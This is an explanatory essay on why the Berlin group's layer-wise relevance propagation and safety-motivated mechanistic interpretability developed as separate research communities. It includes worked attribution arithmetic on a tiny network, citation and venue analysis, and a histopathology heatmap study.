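# Why relevance-propagation research and safety-motivated interpretability developed apart

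## Relevance propagation and safety-motivated interpretability

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Training sets the weights automatically, and a modern network has too many weights for anyone to tell just by reading them why it gave a particular answer. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to make such networks understandable.

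Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, or relevance propagation for short) is one approach to this problem. It is a family of rules that divide a network's output among its neurons and inputs, working backward layer by layer. Researchers in Berlin, here called the Berlin group, published it in 2015 and continued to develop it at the Technical University (TU Berlin), the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and later also the BIFOLD institute.

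Safety-motivated interpretability is research into the inner workings of neural networks by people whose main aim is to prevent failures of advanced AI. Much of it is called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation into parts and steps a person can understand. The term also refers to the community that began this work around 2020, and people now use it loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings, from a strict one that requires causal claims to a broad one that covers all research on interpreting AI.

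### Dividing an output among the inputs

The founding paper of relevance propagation, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), appeared in July 2015. Bach, Binder and colleagues came from TU Berlin, Fraunhofer HHI and the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, with further affiliations in Seoul and Singapore. They wanted to find out, for each individual image, which pixels contributed to a classifier's decision and by how much. A human expert could then check the decision and see which regions deserved a closer look. Half of the paper dealt with neural networks and the other half with "bag of words" classifiers, an older kind that summarises an image by statistics of its small local patterns.

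An attribution is a score for how much an input or internal component contributed to one output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual set-up, in which one picks a single output neuron, normally the one for the correct class, and assigns a score to every input feature. A heatmap, or saliency map, shows these scores as colours over the image or text, commonly with red for features that raised the output and blue for features that lowered it.

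Contribution differs from sensitivity. The gradient of a network measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly, and several earlier methods drew their heatmaps from gradients alone. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, explain the difference with a photograph of a car. Sensitivity scores show what would make the picture more or less of a car to the classifier, while relevance scores show "what makes this image a car at all".

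Relevance propagation measures contributions by treating the output as a fixed quantity to be divided up. Under its conservation property, the relevance scores in each layer add up to the output being explained. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) compares this to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction must flow out again. But conservation alone does little to determine the scores. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which the scores add up correctly but every input gets the same sign as the output, as if every pixel in a picture of a cat were evidence for a cat. They therefore defined relevance propagation as a set of constraints, which many different rules can satisfy.

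The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_i′ a_i′ w_i′j ) R_j

Here a_i is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, w_ij is the weight on its connection to neuron j in the layer above, and R_j is the relevance that neuron j has already received. The fraction is neuron i's share of the total input to neuron j. The outer sum adds up the relevance that neuron i receives from all the neurons it feeds.

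### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on their sum if it is positive and otherwise give zero. There are no biases, the constants that neurons in most networks add to their sums. For the inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 the network computes:

h1 = x1 + x2 = 3

h2 = x1 − x2 = 1

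output = h1 + 2 × h2 = 5

The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. h1 contributed 3 and h2 contributed 2, so those are their relevances. x1 contributed 2 to h1 and x2 contributed 1, so they receive relevances of 2 and 1 from it. For h2, the contributions were 2 from x1 and −1 from x2, for a total of 1, so the shares are 200 percent and −100 percent. The relevance of 2 at h2 therefore becomes 4 for x1 and −2 for x2.

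| | Through h1 | Through h2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x2 = 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The scores add up to 5 in every layer, as conservation requires. The input x2 gets a slightly negative score because it raised h1 but lowered h2, and h2 counts double in the output.

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same numbers without any special rule. While both hidden neurons are active, the network computes (x1 + x2) + 2(x1 − x2), which equals 3x1 − x2. The gradient is therefore 3 for x1 and −1 for x2, so the products are 6 and −1.

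This result does not depend on the chosen numbers. In *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues at Stanford applied the basic rule across two successive layers and found that the middle neuron's activation appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and so cancels. This leaves the activation in the lowest layer multiplied by the weights along the path, and for active ReLUs the product of those weights is the gradient. Ancona and colleagues state the result as a general proposition for networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. A short proof in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also implies that the scores sum to the output. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and any function that scales in this way equals its gradient times its input.

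Ancona and colleagues found that the rule's equivalence to the gradient methods failed with other nonlinearities, such as the sigmoid, where the rule no longer gave meaningful attributions. The rule also loses relevance to biases, so a neuron whose bias supplies a tenth of its sum passes on only nine tenths of its relevance unless the rest is redistributed. When the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the fraction in the basic rule can become very large. Bach and colleagues had already offered two remedies in 2015, a small stabilising term in the denominator and a variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

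Later rules, such as LRP-γ, which Samek and colleagues describe, depart further from the gradient. LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. Setting γ to 1 doubles every positive weight during the backward pass, and the small network's input scores become about 4.67 and 0.33. They still add up to 5, but x2 now counts as weak evidence for the output instead of weak evidence against it. A heatmap thus depends on the rule as well as the network.

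The Berlin group steadily extended the method. In 2017, Arras and colleagues took it from images to text by adding up the relevance of all the numbers that represent a word, which let them colour the words that had led a network to file a newsgroup post under a given topic. A book chapter, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), gave an overview of the technique, and the *Proceedings of the IEEE* accepted a long review by Samek and colleagues in 2021. By then the method had versions for recurrent networks and networks that process graphs, but rules tailored to the transformers behind today's language models were not yet fully developed.

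### Reading algorithms off the weights

In 2018 Chris Olah began trying to explain individual neurons of a vision network from their weights. On 10 March 2020 he and five co-authors at OpenAI published an essay on this work in *Distill*, an online journal. The essay opened a series called the Circuits thread, which ran until April 2021. The term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in that series and was coined to distinguish the work from saliency maps.

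*Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), makes three claims, which it calls speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to some recognisable property of the input. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which are small sets of connected components that each carry out a particular behaviour of a network. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks, though the essay describes its evidence for this as only anecdotal.

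Olah and colleagues' leading example is a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each of these neurons responds to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. They looked at the weights connecting these neurons to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Between detectors of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron in effect detects a matching piece of curve at each point. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights and inhibit the later neuron.

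Other neurons in the same network respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such "polysemantic" neurons make circuits hard to read, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that researchers can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. To address the problem, researchers later built sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite work from 2023 as the first to use them on language models.

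Several people involved in the Circuits thread had meanwhile moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and switched from vision to language models. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which studied transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and other language models. They give safety as their motive. Developers kept discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in large models years after training them, and reverse engineering might help explain such problems and perhaps anticipate those of powerful models that did not exist yet.

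Elhage and colleagues started with very small models. GPT-3 has 96 layers; theirs had two at most, and consisted only of attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. (Strictly speaking, these models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) A model with no attention layer can predict the next word only from the current one. With one layer, a head can also use an earlier word to adjust the odds of the next. With two layers, pairs of heads can form what the researchers call induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Elhage and colleagues had much less success with MLP layers, the other half of an ordinary transformer, and call this a major weakness of their work.

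Mechanistic researchers also test their accounts by intervening in a network. The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces one internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. In the two-input network, the input (1, 1) gives hidden activations h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. If h2 is set to that 0 while the network runs on (2, 1), the output falls from 5 to 3. Patching h1 instead, from 3 to 2, lowers the output only to 4. The patching effects are therefore 1 for h1 and 2 for h2, whereas the relevances were 3 and 2. They differ because patching compares two particular inputs, while the basic relevance rule uses only one.

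Patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching is a faster way to estimate the effects. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. For the small network, this gives −2 and −1, which match the measured changes exactly because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons. In a deep network, the results are only approximate.

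### What counted as a finished result

The Berlin group produced explanations of individual decisions, usually as heatmaps. Samek, Arras and colleagues' *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter on the method, describes a competition-winning image classifier that turned out to recognise horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A good heatmap can reveal this kind of problem, which would not have shown up in accuracy figures because the tag was in the test images too.

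A heatmap also had to be faithful, meaning that it had to match what the network computes rather than what looks plausible to a person. The group's standard test was pixel-flipping, which removes pixels from the image in order of relevance, starting with the highest, fills the gaps with a simple estimate from the surroundings, and records the network's output after each step. The faster the output drops, the better the heatmap has identified the pixels that mattered. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues add that explanations should be understandable to people and efficient to compute. Relevance propagation produced about 204 explanations a second for VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many versions of the input, and 2.4 for covering up parts of the image one after another.

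Mechanistic interpretability researchers considered a result finished when they could say what algorithm a part of the network runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the ultimate aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Nobody had achieved that for a large network when the Circuits thread began, but Olah and colleagues applied a demanding standard to small parts. They offered seven lines of evidence for their account of curve detectors. For example, they generated images that made the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and rotated real images to see one detector stop firing as its neighbour started. They also set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their account of how it works, and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. They argued that anyone who understands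 a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

The small network shows how a relevance heatmap differs from a mechanistic account. For the inputs (2, 1), the relevance scores are 6 and −1. For (1, 2), the neuron h2 outputs zero, the network outputs 3, and the scores are 1 and 2, so x2's score is now positive. A mechanistic account would cover both cases with one rule: for positive inputs, the network computes 3x1 − x2 if x1 is larger and x1 + x2 otherwise. No one can write such a formula for VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, but producing a relevance heatmap for it takes only about three times as long as running the network once. Olah and colleagues, by contrast, reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons.

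The two traditions made little use of each other's work, even though their underlying arithmetic is closely related. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient of a network as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, with the weights along each path multiplied together. Elhage and colleagues similarly expand their small transformers into a sum of paths from the input word to the prediction. Both traditions followed numbers through a network's layers to try to work out which parts had produced an output.

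## How separate the communities were, and whether they knew each other's work

Research communities can be separate in four ways. Their members may not cite each other, may publish in different places, may have few colleagues in common, or may use different methods. The kind of separation matters here because wider reading might have changed what safety researchers did if they had never heard of relevance propagation, but would have made little difference if they knew about it and preferred other methods.

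### Citations of the Berlin group's work

Readers expect a reviewer to know the neighbouring literature, so reviews of mechanistic interpretability are a reasonable place to look. Bereska and Gavves name relevance propagation and cite its founding paper. They list it among popular attribution techniques, next to Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps from the later layers of an image network, and DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed at Stanford. They see some uses for attribution, such as checking decisions and detecting bias. But they describe attribution as tracing predictions back to inputs "using gradients", and they write that attribution methods "still neglect the model's internal architecture".

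Neither description fits relevance propagation well. Its later rules depart from the gradient on purpose, and all of its rules use the weights and activations of every layer. In the two-input network above, the hidden neurons received relevances of 3 and 2 before either input received a score. However, the Berlin group usually published only the last step, a heatmap over the input. Someone who knew the method from the heatmaps could easily think that it ignored the hidden layers.

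*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), sets out to trace mechanistic methods to research from before 2020. It connects sparse autoencoders to 1990s work on sparse coding, and compares today's searches for circuits to work from the same decade that extracted simple automata from recurrent networks. It gives relevance propagation a smaller role, citing the 2015 paper alongside SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate the importance of inputs by varying them. The survey treats these works as part of an earlier discussion that later arguments about attention resembled.

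Their section on input attribution covers SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and gradient-based saliency maps, but not relevance propagation. They also note, citing papers from 2024, that these techniques begin to overlap with mechanistic methods when researchers apply them to a network's internal representations. Relevance propagation had been assigning scores to internal neurons since 2015.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) does not cite the paper that introduced relevance propagation. Its reference list runs to hundreds of entries, but none has Arras, Montavon or Samek as first author. The review's introduction does describe how attribution developed, with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME as examples. The review also cites at least six papers that question the reliability of saliency maps and similar explanations. One of these, by Heo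 and colleagues, shows how to alter a network so that its relevance-propagation heatmaps are misleading.

The review cites a 1988 paper by Mozer and Smolensky on trimming a network by assessing the "relevance" of its parts, so a lack of interest in old work doesn't explain why it omits the Berlin papers. But the omission can't establish that its 29 authors were unaware of them. Perhaps some knew the papers well and did not think them worth a line in a review of open problems. The citations in the other reviews are also weak evidence of knowledge, because a writer can copy the name of a method from somebody else's list.

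### Related methods with different ancestors

Mechanistic researchers came close to the Berlin group's technique by a different route when they developed attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the language model Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations that one might want to patch for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

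Kramár and colleagues credit the approximation to two papers from 2016 and 2017 and to Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, who proposed attribution patching in 2022. The 2017 paper, by Molchanov and colleagues, is about making networks more efficient by pruning, which means deleting parts of them.

The arithmetic is nevertheless closely related to relevance propagation. Each estimate is the change in an activation times its gradient. If the replacement activations are zero, the estimates in the small network are −3 for h1, which has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 1, and −2 for h2, which has an activation of 1 and a gradient of 2. These are the two neurons' relevances with the sign reversed, because patching estimates how the output would change without each neuron. The match holds for the basic relevance rule in any ReLU network without biases. Kramár and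 colleagues, however, take the replacement values from a real second prompt instead of using zeros, so their scores estimate the effects of differences between two inputs.

They also found that the plain gradient sometimes failed. When an attention head already puts almost all its weight on one token, small changes have little effect and the gradient is nearly zero, even though a large change could matter a great deal. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. The gradient can also fail when a component affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel, because a small error in the estimate for one route can make the component look unimportant. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one layer after another and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

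The Berlin group had met a related cancellation problem in 2015, though there it made the scores too large, and had also responded by changing the backward pass. Each side discovered without the other's help that a plain gradient was not enough. They lost the benefit of shared experience, but the loss was limited because the Berlin group's stabilising term for a fraction would not have repaired an estimate of attention patching.

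By this stage, both traditions accepted backward attribution. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the mechanistic community had given up its early aim of keeping its methods separate from saliency methods, and they cite attribution patching as an example.

### Where each side published

The Berlin group published in places that academics routinely search. The founding paper came out in *PLOS ONE*, a general scientific journal, and later accounts of the method appeared in an engineering journal and in edited books. The group also presented it at a 2016 workshop on language processing, held at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Berlin.

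That workshop paper shows that the communities were not neatly separated by venue. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention it as a case of language researchers borrowing a saliency method from computer vision, but three of its five authors, Montavon, Müller and Samek, had also co-written the founding paper of relevance propagation. They brought the method to language researchers themselves, several years before the mechanistic community turned to language models.

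Mechanistic research appeared first in *Distill* and then on a website that Anthropic's researchers maintained. *Distill* articles had formal citations, so outsiders could find and cite them, but the discussion that followed was harder to find. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, researchers shared most mechanistic work until mid-2023 on blogs and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two forums where people discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also used Discord and Slack groups and held invitation-only workshops. They seldom published in academic venues and often did not post their findings on the preprint servers that most machine-learning researchers read.

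Some of the separation was deliberate. A few people in the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability research because they feared it would help developers build more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics. Those who favoured secrecy had few readers by choice, not because of where they happened to publish.

Forum posts remained part of the literature even after the community began submitting papers to conferences. Sharkey and colleagues cite more than twenty posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. In 2026, Barez and colleagues' overview of the field still used two colours to separate formally published work from work without peer review.

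A researcher who relied on academic databases would have seen very little work on mechanistic interpretability. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, one of the largest of these databases. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. "Explainable artificial intelligence", the label used for much of the work on heatmaps, returned 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. The ratio fell from about 310 to 1 in 2022 to about 85 to 1 in 2024.

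These figures understate the amount of mechanistic research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that the databases omit blogs and forums, and that some researchers did mechanistic work without using the term. The counts also measure the size of each literature, not the citations between them. They do show that a Berlin researcher could have kept up with the indexed literature in 2022 and still missed nearly all of the mechanistic work. Safety researchers had less excuse for missing the Berlin papers, which they could find with an ordinary search if they looked for attribution at all.

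The Berlin group published its founding paper and its 2019 overview chapter before the Circuits thread began, so neither could have cited it. The mechanistic community did not yet exist during the first five years of relevance propagation.

### A similar split among language researchers

The mechanistic community also grew apart from researchers who studied language models with much the same aims. This split is a useful comparison because the usual contrasts between Berlin and the safety community do not apply. The language researchers did not mainly produce heatmaps, and they did not depend on the Berlin group's funding.

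Saphra and Wiegreffe date the first focused studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks to around 2016. Researchers in natural language processing looked for neurons that tracked grammar or sentiment and studied what individual attention heads did. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and soon became one of the most popular at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

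The founders of mechanistic interpretability came from computer vision, where this literature had little standing. Saphra counted papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning and found that more than three times as many cited the leading computer-vision conference as cited any ACL conference. When Olah named the new approach that year, most machine-learning researchers thought in terms of image classifiers, and most took interpretability to mean saliency maps. Circuit analysis was a departure from saliency maps, but in language processing it was closer to a continuation of existing work. When the Circuits researchers moved to language models in 2021, however, they did not join the researchers already doing that work.

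Neither community knew enough about the other. Mechanistic researchers may have taken language researchers' absence from their forums as a lack of interest, while many language researchers did not realise a second community was growing there. Popular introductions to mechanistic interpretability often covered no work from before 2021 or 2022. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups of language researchers had used it in 2020.

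Complaints began once mechanistic papers reached academic conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote in 2023 that a paper on reading and controlling a model's internal representations had not engaged with about five years of earlier work, including better baselines. Others complained that the newcomers were reinventing probes or ignoring papers from ACL conferences. Saphra and Wiegreffe collected many of these complaints on social media, mostly from language-processing researchers, so the complaints are better evidence of annoyance than of how often mechanistic researchers repeated old work. The error about activation patching is more persuasive because anyone can check the dates.

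Kowalska and Kwaśnicka similarly say that mechanistic interpretability developed separately because so much of it appeared on blogs and forums. But they rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for their account of the two communities, so this is not independent confirmation.

The word "mechanistic" itself came to mark the division. Relevance propagation qualifies under only two of the four senses that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish:

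| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that explains a network through causal mechanisms inside it | No, because it assigns scores without intervening |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a network's activations or weights | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | No |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research on AI, especially on language models | Yes |

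The narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" gives a principled reason to exclude relevance propagation. It would also exclude much research called mechanistic because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe observe, mechanistic researchers now seldom refer to causality when they define their field. In the narrow cultural sense, the label depends on who did the research rather than on the method. Nanda's 2022 guide said that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. It counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper it credited with the technique.

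Using this sense as evidence for a split is somewhat circular, because Saphra and Wiegreffe assign papers to a community by their lead authors' background and contacts. Sorting papers this way almost guarantees finding two social groups. It cannot by itself show that the groups did different science, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language processing they mostly did not.

This comparison weakens the idea that only a difference in goals could have kept the communities apart. Researchers with similar goals and methods also failed to read each other's work, and separate venues and routes into the field seem to have been enough to cause this. They may not have been enough in Berlin's case, because the Berlin group also differed from the safety community in its methods and in what it wanted from an explanation. Either difference could have kept the two apart even if they had attended the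 same conference.

### The charge of insularity

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, made a broader complaint in a 2023 series of posts on the Alignment Forum. He argued that interpretability research in the AI safety community had become insular and that its members kept renaming problems other researchers had already studied. Superposition, for example, overlapped with what machine-learning researchers had long discussed as disentanglement, the problem of getting a network to represent separate factors separately. Casper belonged to the safety community and was writing for its own forum, so hostility between rival fields doesn't explain his complaint.

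At a BlackboxNLP panel later that year, Nanda conceded part of the charge: mechanistic researchers had begun to submit to general machine-learning conferences but not to the specialised language venues with similar aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention one practical obstacle, the ACL's restrictive policy on preprints, which it has since relaxed. That policy may explain why researchers did not submit papers there, but it does not explain why they did not read the papers that others had published.

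A stronger answer to the charge is that the newcomers brought energy and new results as well as new names, even if they had read little of the earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who document the friction in detail, also credit the mechanistic community with much of the recent growth and popularity of interpretability. They report that language researchers were excited by the discovery of induction heads, which went beyond earlier descriptions of single attention heads by explaining how pairs of heads work together.

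The mechanistic community also became less insular and began to include its critics from language processing. By 2025 Casper and Nanda had both co-written the review by Sharkey and colleagues, as had Mor Geva, whose research on transformers had appeared at language-processing conferences. Geva, Saphra and several other language researchers co-wrote Barez and colleagues' survey in 2026. Neither review had an author who gave TU Berlin, Fraunhofer HHI or BIFOLD as an affiliation, so the Berlin group was still absent from the community's largest joint reviews.

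Contact with the Berlin group's newer work was nevertheless starting. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include its SemanticLens, which organises a network's components by meaning, in their survey of mechanistic techniques. They present it simply as another way to look inside a model. By then, at least some reviewers were sorting tools by what they did rather than by which community had built them.

### People who connected the two sides

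Many mechanistic researchers had no earlier connection to academic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe people who came from outside language processing, or even outside machine learning, because they believed that language models might threaten human existence and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Since 2021, the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) has been one of the main routes into the field. Philanthropic grants and student societies at elite universities also drew in young researchers. Someone who entered this way in 2022 could easily have learned about circuits and sparse autoencoders without reading any of the relevance-propagation papers from Berlin.

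Olah, a founder of safety-motivated interpretability, used a close relative of relevance propagation on a network's hidden layers two years before he introduced circuits as an alternative to saliency maps. In 2018, while at Google, he and six co-authors published *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in *Distill*. The article combined pictures of what neurons respond to with attribution, and it traced an image classifier's output to its hidden layers as well as to its pixels. To do so, they multiplied each activation by its gradient, which gives the same result as the basic relevance rule in a ReLU network without biases.

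Researchers also moved between Berlin and Google. Pieter-Jan Kindermans worked at TU Berlin before he joined Google, and in 2019 he and seven others published *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Three of his co-authors, Maximilian Alber, Kristof Schütt and Sven Dähne, were at TU Berlin, and he and the other four were at Google. The review by Sharkey and colleagues cites this critique of heatmaps, one of the six critical papers in its references, but not the Berlin group's founding paper.

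Been Kim, who also co-wrote that critique, later worked with Thomas McGrath and Martin Wattenberg on a study of the chess concepts that the program AlphaZero had learned. McGrath and Wattenberg both co-wrote the 2025 review, so two steps of co-authorship connect TU Berlin to one of the mechanistic community's central documents. News of the Berlin research very likely had a way to reach the people who shaped the field, although these links don't show that anyone recommended relevance propagation.

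### Not knowing a method and not wanting it

Unfamiliarity can explain the gap only if safety researchers did not know about relevance propagation, were unaware of it because the two communities had separate venues, and would have been willing to use the method had they known about it.

The founders seem much more likely to have rejected at least the general approach than to have been unaware of it. Olah had used attribution himself and, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, has confirmed more than once that he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. He chose it after several critical papers had made researchers more sceptical of such methods.

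Still, researchers could reject saliency maps without having examined relevance propagation. Saphra and Wiegreffe include the 2015 paper in a list of gradient-based saliency methods, without mentioning its conservation property or its scores for hidden neurons. Researchers who met the method only in such a list would have had little reason to examine it separately, and could have accepted the general verdict on that category without learning of the features that might have interested them.

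For people who arrived after 2021, ignorance of relevance propagation is a more likely explanation. Their introductions to the field started with recent work, and many of them had not studied machine learning at a university. But where the papers were published was probably not the only cause, because these newcomers learned what to read from people who had already turned away from saliency maps. If the Berlin group had posted its papers on the Alignment Forum, it would have reached these readers, but it would still have had to persuade them that an attribution method could help with reverse engineering.

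The most uncertain part is whether mechanistic researchers would have listened. Bereska and Gavves knew of relevance propagation and did not treat it as a tool for mechanistic research. But mechanistic researchers had no lasting objection to backward attribution once activation patching took too much compute for large models. They adopted a gradient-based estimate and worked to correct its errors, and in 2025 RelP replaced the gradient in attribution patching with relevance rules. This suggests that at least some of them would have used the Berlin group's rules earlier if someone had presented them as a way to score internal components with little compute, rather than as a way to colour pixels.

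## Explaining a decision to a person and reverse-engineering a network

The Berlin group wanted to know why a network gave a particular output for a particular input, while mechanistic researchers wanted to know what algorithm the network's weights implement. Researchers may ignore work they know about if it answers a question they are not asking. The two communities would have had a good reason to stay apart if progress on either question had been useless for answering the other.

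### Two questions about one classifier

Explaining a decision concerns a single input, while reverse-engineering a network concerns all inputs, or at least all inputs of a certain kind. A relevance heatmap divides the network's output f(x) among the pixels of one picture x, and every other picture needs its own heatmap. Reverse-engineering should produce a description that a person can follow, that matches the steps inside the network, and that correctly predicts f(x) for pictures nobody has tried.

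InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors, also has a neuron that detects cars. Olah (2023) explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that its inputs include earlier neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights on these connections vary by position, favouring windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah considers this the simplest possible account of the neuron, because the weights themselves are the code.

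Suppose the network classifies a photograph as a car, and the heatmap gives nearly all the relevance to the windows and wheels. The scores account for the whole output, so the heatmap is a complete explanation of this one decision. But a network that only counted windows and wheels, regardless of their positions, could produce the same heatmap. To learn that this network responds more strongly when the windows are above the wheels, a researcher has to examine its weights or test it on rearranged pictures.

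Someone who understands the car detector, however, does not yet know why the network classified a given photograph as a car. The windows may have supplied most of the evidence because a hedge hid the wheels, or the output may have depended mainly on other neurons. Finding out requires running the network on that photograph and measuring how much each part of the image and each neuron contributed.

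Two relevance rules gave different scores for the same decision of the two-input network above. Even a complete account of the algorithm, in this case the network's formula, doesn't determine which scores are right, because the rules define "contribution" differently.

The Berlin group knew that a heatmap was a partial answer. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues wrote in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019) that an ideal explanation "would extract the whole causal chain from input to output", but that none was available yet. Most researchers settled for scoring pixels or other input features, which they could do without understanding any individual neuron. Lapuschkin and colleagues valued these scores because they took little computation and were easy to interpret. By then, Olah had begun to study neurons one at a time.

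### Heatmaps in the pathology laboratory

Medicine was a natural place to use explanations of single decisions. Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining stained slices of tissue under a microscope, so they can compare a heatmap with what they would have looked at themselves. Frederick Klauschen of the Charité, who co-wrote the founding paper on relevance propagation, later took part in a study of this use.

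*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2020) used GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The researchers started from a version trained on ordinary photographs and retrained it separately for three kinds of cancer. A pathologist marked areas of tissue on slides from a public collection. The researchers cut these areas into squares of 200 by 200 pixels, set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, and trained each network to tell squares with tumour from squares without.

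| Cancer | Cases | Squares | Share with tumour | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (skin) | 38 | 26,746 | 71.6% | 0.87 |
| Breast | 72 | 2,748 | 84.0% | 0.95 |
| Lung | 39 | 13,165 | 36.5% | 0.90 |

The F1 score penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. It measures performance on whole squares, so it can't show which cells mattered. A pathologist therefore labelled 8,486 individual cells, and the team checked whether cancer cells received more relevance than other structures. All three networks clearly beat chance on a scale where chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

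The melanoma network did worst at low levels of relevance. On two of its five test images, it assigned some relevance to lymphocytes, immune cells that had moved into the tumour. Without those two images, its score was 0.94. If most tumours in a training set contain lymphocytes, a network may learn to classify tissue as cancerous wherever they appear, and an F1 score would not reveal this.

Hägele and colleagues also ran three experiments with deliberately flawed training data:

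- They put a square of 5 by 5 pixels, in a colour close to that of the stain, in the corner of every cancer image. The network reached a test accuracy of 100 percent, and its heatmaps highlighted the corner instead of the tissue.
- They used 2,116 images whose labels described only the cell in the centre. The network concentrated on the centre and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on randomly shifted crops spread the relevance more evenly and improved the area under the curve, their measure of detection, by 5 percent.
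- They left necrosis (dead tissue) out of the melanoma training data. The network then treated half of the necrotic regions they examined as evidence of cancer.

The researchers had introduced or exaggerated the flaws in these experiments, so they knew what to look for. The lymphocytes are better evidence that heatmaps can reveal something unexpected. But the study did not test whether heatmaps helped pathologists make better diagnoses, so its results mainly concern the people who build and check such networks. Hägele and colleagues place all three experiments on flawed data in the development phase of a product. They also suggest that heatmaps could speed up the approval of medical products by letting outside reviewers check a network.

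They acknowledge that a diagnosis can depend on how cells are arranged, and that heatmaps cannot show this clearly and intuitively. A heatmap for the car detector has the same problem, because it can highlight the windows and wheels without showing that their relative position matters.

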